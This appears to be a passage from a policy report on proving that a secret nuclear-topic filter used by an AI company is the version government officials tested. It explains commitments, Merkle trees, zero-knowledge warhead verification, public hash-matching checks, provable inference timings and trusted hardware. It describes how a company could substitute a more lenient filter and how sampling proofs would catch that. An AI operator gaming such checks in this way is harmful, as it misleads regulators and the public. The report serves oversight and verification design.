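| Coverage of the indicator list | About 80% (95% range: 63% to 90%), based on 30 topics that a second team of cleared experts chose without seeing the list |
| Who checked | A Defense Department research center ran the sealed test and estimated coverage, at government expense. A private auditor, whom we paid, repeated the public test |
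| What we and the government withheld | The indicator list, the sealed examples, the scores for each topic and the names of the missing topics |

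## Proving facts about a filter without revealing its rules

A company can state that officials tested version 3.2 of its filter and that the same version now checks its users' conversations, but readers can't confirm either claim without the filter itself. Publishing the filter would let them check, but it would also help people get around it. Cryptographers can prove a specific fact about a secret file without showing the file. Their methods were far too slow for large language models until recently, but they have become much faster since 2025.

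### Fixing a list or a filter at a date

A commitment is a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. To make one, a company runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The company publishes the string and keeps the file. If it later gives the file to a judge or an auditor, they can recompute the string and compare it with the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string, so a match shows that the company hasn't altered the file since publication.

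A fingerprint alone doesn't hide a file whose contents are easy to guess. If the bakery published the fingerprint of its dough's resting time, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every whole number of minutes up to 600 and find the match. The bakery can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint. NNSA would need to do the same with its indicator list, because a foreign government could guess some of the entries from the Department of Energy's public booklet. An official would probably still have to decide whether the fingerprint of a restricted document is safe to publish.

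An agency can also structure a commitment as a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal one entry and keep the others hidden. It fingerprints each entry with its own random number, fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains. With 64 entries, the agency could show a judge that entry 17 was on the list in March by handing over that entry, its random number and six other fingerprints.

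A company could commit to ten filters in January and later produce whichever one suited it. To close this loophole, it would have to publish all its commitments in one public log and say at the time which version was in use.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Commitments show only that a file is unchanged. To prove a claim about its contents, cryptographers use zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Physicists have since adapted it to nuclear warheads.

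An inspector under a disarmament treaty may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its secret design. Earlier proposals put an electronic "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector to strip out sensitive data. Physics World notes that the inspector could use such a device to steal secrets, or the inspected country could rig it to pass harmless objects as warheads. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, adds that these barriers complicate inspections and are hard to certify. It proposes a method that never records the sensitive data.

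In the bakery, for example, two jars hold the same number of raisins, somewhere below 100, and the baker wants to prove that they match without revealing the number. The baker secretly fills two bags, each with enough raisins to bring one jar up to 100. An inspector decides at random which bag to empty into which jar, then counts the raisins in each jar. If the baker is honest, both counts come to 100. The inspector expected that number anyway, so the inspector learns only that the jars matched.

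If the jars really held 30 and 40, the baker could prepare bags of 70 and 60 to compensate. But the inspector has an even chance of pairing them the other way, which gives totals of 90 and 110. A cheating baker would pass one round half the time, but would pass five rounds, with fresh bags each time, only one time in 32. For warheads, Glaser (2015) gives similar figures of 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five.

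In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves tiny bubbles in an array of detectors. Normally, the bubble counts would form a secret shadow picture of the object. To hide it, the owner preloads two arrays with bubbles that form the negative of a reference warhead's picture. The inspector chooses which array to use on the reference and which to use on the object under test. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with about the same total, so the picture is blank. If someone has removed or replaced material, part of a picture appears.

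Chance variation in the counts could still leak information. If neutrons add *m* bubbles to a detector on average, the number varies by about √*m*, so an inspector who knew that the preload was exact could estimate *m* from the scatter. The owner can prevent this by making the preload random too. The neutron count follows a Poisson distribution. If the preload is also Poisson, with an average of 5,000 − *m*, the total is Poisson with an average of 5,000, the maximum count in Glaser's simulations, so the scatter no longer depends on *m*. That scatter is about 71 bubbles, or 1.4%, and a smaller difference at a single detector could go unnoticed.

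*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presented simulations by Glaser, Barak and Goldston in which the method could distinguish objects with missing material well while revealing no information. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a physical demonstration that confirmed two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (also 2016) described an alternative from MIT that protects the measurement with a physical equivalent of a hash function.

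Checking warheads against a reference works only if the reference is a real warhead, because an inspector who started with a fake would approve every matching fake. Similarly, an outsider could confirm that the filter in use matches the one officials tested, but the match would show little about the filter's quality if the officials' test was poor.

### Secret lists of illegal images

Online services look for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a fingerprint of each uploaded image with a secret list. These fingerprints, called perceptual hashes, stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. In 2021 Apple proposed a version for its photo service that would match images without showing users the list or showing Apple the images that didn't match. Critics worried, among other things, that a government could have other material added to the list, since outsiders couldn't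 read it. Apple later dropped the plan.

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer sorted the criticism into distrust of the list and distrust of the software. They acknowledged that technology can't fully resolve either, and designed three partial remedies.

A service can prove that outside groups approved its list of banned images. In simplified form, each group checks the list and digitally signs a cryptographic commitment to it, and the software on a phone rejects any list without enough signatures. A government that wanted to add a political image would need approval from several organizations, which should preferably be in different countries.

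With the second remedy, the service proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list. In a simplified version, the service has a secret number *k*. It turns each listed image into a number *h* and publishes *h*<sup>*k*</sup>, using arithmetic modulo a very large prime. Without *k*, nobody can work out whether a given image is on the published list. The service also publishes *g*<sup>*k*</sup> for a standard number *g*, which commits it to one value of *k*. To clear a news photograph with the number *y*, the service releases *y*<sup>*k*</sup> and a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same *k*. Anyone can then search the published list for *y*<sup>*k*</sup> and see that it isn't there.

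Under the third remedy, users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their images. A nuclear filter could tell people about mistaken flags in a similar way.

Scheffler and colleagues report that all three protocols are practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. Their code, published as CITP's *public-verification* (2021), was written for Apple's design.

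NNSA could adopt the signatures almost unchanged. Two weapons laboratories could each read the indicator list and sign its commitment, and an AI company could refuse any revision without both signatures. Proving that something is not on the list is less useful. A museum curator's question won't appear word for word on a list of topics and technical details, but the filter may flag it anyway. The company would need to prove which label the filter gives that question.

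The company would also have to choose the questions carefully. If anyone could demand proof that a question was harmless, the company's failure to supply it could suggest that the question was sensitive. The company could avoid most of this risk by using a fixed set of questions from areas that regulations presume to be unclassified.

### Proving what a neural network computed

A filter of this kind is a neural network, and most of its work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Checking a multiplication can be much cheaper than repeating it. If a company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

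*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2 billion, the check accepts a wrong product *C* at most about once in 2 billion tries.

This check requires seeing the matrices, so proof systems use a related one that works on commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual method, sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms to *n* short rounds of random challenges. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. It commits to the filter's weights beforehand, so it can't substitute others. Random masks hide the weights. A hash function can supply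 the challenges, so the company can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Producing the proof is much slower than running the model because AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while a proof needs exact whole numbers. The company must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that, for one training step on a model with 7 billion parameters, a proof system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The system handled one layer at a time so that the work fitted on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

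### Proving times and costs in 2026

In November 2025, *DiFR* described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for language models in production, citing a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. A year later, the fastest systems take a few hundredths of a second or less per token on larger models. The figures in the table come from *DiFR*, Xia and colleagues, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

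| System | Model size | Average proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch (2025) | 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | 8 billion | 150 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds |

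These comparisons are inexact because the systems ran on different hardware, and several of the faster ones processed thousands of tokens at once, which lowers the time per token. Still, those differences are too small to explain all of the improvement. The time required also grows more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the parts of the computation it covered took 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens on a 0.125-billion-parameter model and 130.6 seconds on a model 104 times as large.

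Sable needs 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request on one graphics chip. Each proof at that length is about 135 megabytes. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and would be a poor choice for a filter whose weights might contain traces of NNSA's list.

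FlashProve hides the model's weights. Anthropic announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and released it as open-source software. The headline of Constantin's report, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), presents it as a way to identify the model behind an answer. By default, each proof checks only one token of output. This is a serious restriction for a chatbot's long reply but hardly matters for a filter, which could answer with a single token meaning "concerning" or "benign".

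Proving every decision would still take a lot of computing. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as the model ordinarily takes to read the same text. At FlashProve's rate of 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, a service that filtered a billion tokens a day would need about 104 chips running constantly, or fewer with a smaller filter. If the company instead proved a random one in 10,000 decisions, proving would add less than 1% to the filter's computing.

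The difficulty of the proof also depends on the filter's design. A probe reads the main model's activations, so proving a probe's label means proving the main model's computation too. The labels of a separate model that reads only text would be much easier to prove, even though that model takes more compute to run.

Engineers would also have to deal with rounding. The proofs in Sable and FlashProve cover a whole-number copy of a model, which sometimes gives different outputs from the original. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A filter chooses between only two labels, so it would probably disagree with its copy much less often, and mostly on borderline conversations. The simplest solution is to use the whole-number version everywhere, including in the government's test. In Solberg's measurements, the whole-number version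 took 2.7 times as long as a standard 8-bit version to read a large batch of prompts. That slowdown might be acceptable for a small filter.

Spot checks on a separate, moderately sized filter are therefore feasible, though engineers would have to adapt tools built for chat models. Proofs for every conversation probably require too much computation for now.

Some methods take less computation but offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes committing to a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then opening a few of them for inspection. Each inspection also exposes some of the weights, so this method is also a poor fit for a filter whose rules must stay secret.

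### Running a secret test on a secret filter

If neither the company nor the government wanted to show its file to the other in a sealed test, they could use secure multi-party computation. This method splits each secret number into random-looking shares. For example, the company could split 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, or 7 after dropping the hundreds. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. Two computers can add secrets by each adding its own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that this communication makes up much of the method's considerable overhead. Homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer calculate on encrypted data, avoids these messages but is also slow.

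Trusted hardware is much faster. A special chip runs a program in protected memory, where its data is also kept, and signs a statement identifying the program. NNSA could load encrypted examples, the company could load an encrypted filter, and the chip would release only the score. But both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, that includes trusting its master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical signs such as timing.

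Neither approach seems necessary for the sealed test. Anthropic has already let NNSA test Claude itself, so it could presumably lend the agency a small filter. Sending protected examples to a company's computers would also raise the new legal question of whether encrypted data or random shares still "contain" Restricted Data. The score would reveal just as much about the examples with any of these methods.

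Trusted hardware looks more useful after the test. The company could run its filter on trusted chips every day and publish signed statements identifying the version, which would take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof for each conversation. The government's test examples would never be on those chips, so a flaw in the chips couldn't reveal them.

### Following version A from the test to the public

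In this invented case, a company wants to show that the filter its users encounter is the one the government tested.

| Date | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The company commits to version A, including its weights and the score at which it flags a conversation | Commitment A |
| January 11 | Officials commit to 500 secret examples and their labels | Commitment T |
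| January 18 | Officials receive version A, confirm that it matches commitment A, and test it | A signed statement that the filter in commitment A scored about 80% on the examples in commitment T |
| February 1 | A university researcher sends the company 200 harmless questions | The questions |
| February 2 | The company returns 200 labels, with a proof that the filter in commitment A produces each one | The labels and proofs |

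Suppose version A labels 199 of the questions benign and one concerning. The researcher can verify every label without seeing the weights, the list or the secret examples. If the company had substituted a more lenient version B, it could not have produced a valid proof for any question on which the two versions disagreed. Commitment T also prevents officials from quietly changing the examples before they test the next version.

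The 200 proofs would take about half an hour on one H100 at FlashProve's speed, with up to 1,024 tokens per question, so the company could repeat the check every week.

So far, the researcher knows only how version A behaves on those 200 questions. The company could keep version A for tests and use version B on its customers. To rule this out, the company would record a commitment to each real conversation and its label at the time. The researcher would later choose some of these conversations at random, and the company would prove that version A gives each recorded label. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can hide the text of the conversations too.

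The number of conversations the researcher needs to sample depends on how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including a disagreement. A sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance, and the proofs would take nearly eight hours on one chip.

The company might also leave conversations out of the record, by accident or otherwise. It could give users a receipt with each reply so that they could check that their conversation was included. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, in which all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers is fingerprinted. Inspectors can then rerun chosen portions and compare the results. Fingerprinting small portions means storing more fingerprints, but if one fingerprint covered a month of traffic, inspectors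 would have to recompute the whole month to check any of it.

### Claims that no proof can cover

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a computer can check exactly, such as "Version A labels this question benign." It can't show that the indicator list describes most of what is dangerous, because experts must judge what is dangerous and whether a broad entry covers it. NNSA could commit to its classified criteria as well as the list, but it would have no formula for comparing the two.

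If NNSA left an important subject off both the list and the secret examples, the commitments would still match and the proofs would still be valid. The proofs would also be valid if the list were too broad, although the researcher's 200 questions might expose some of the harm. They can show that the filter leaves particular textbook questions alone, but not that it leaves alone every question a student might ask.

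Cryptography can at least record who judged the list's coverage. After a second team of cleared experts estimated the coverage, the team could sign a statement tied to the list's cryptographic commitment. If NNSA later changed an entry, the signed statement would no longer match the list, and the team would have to reassess the coverage.
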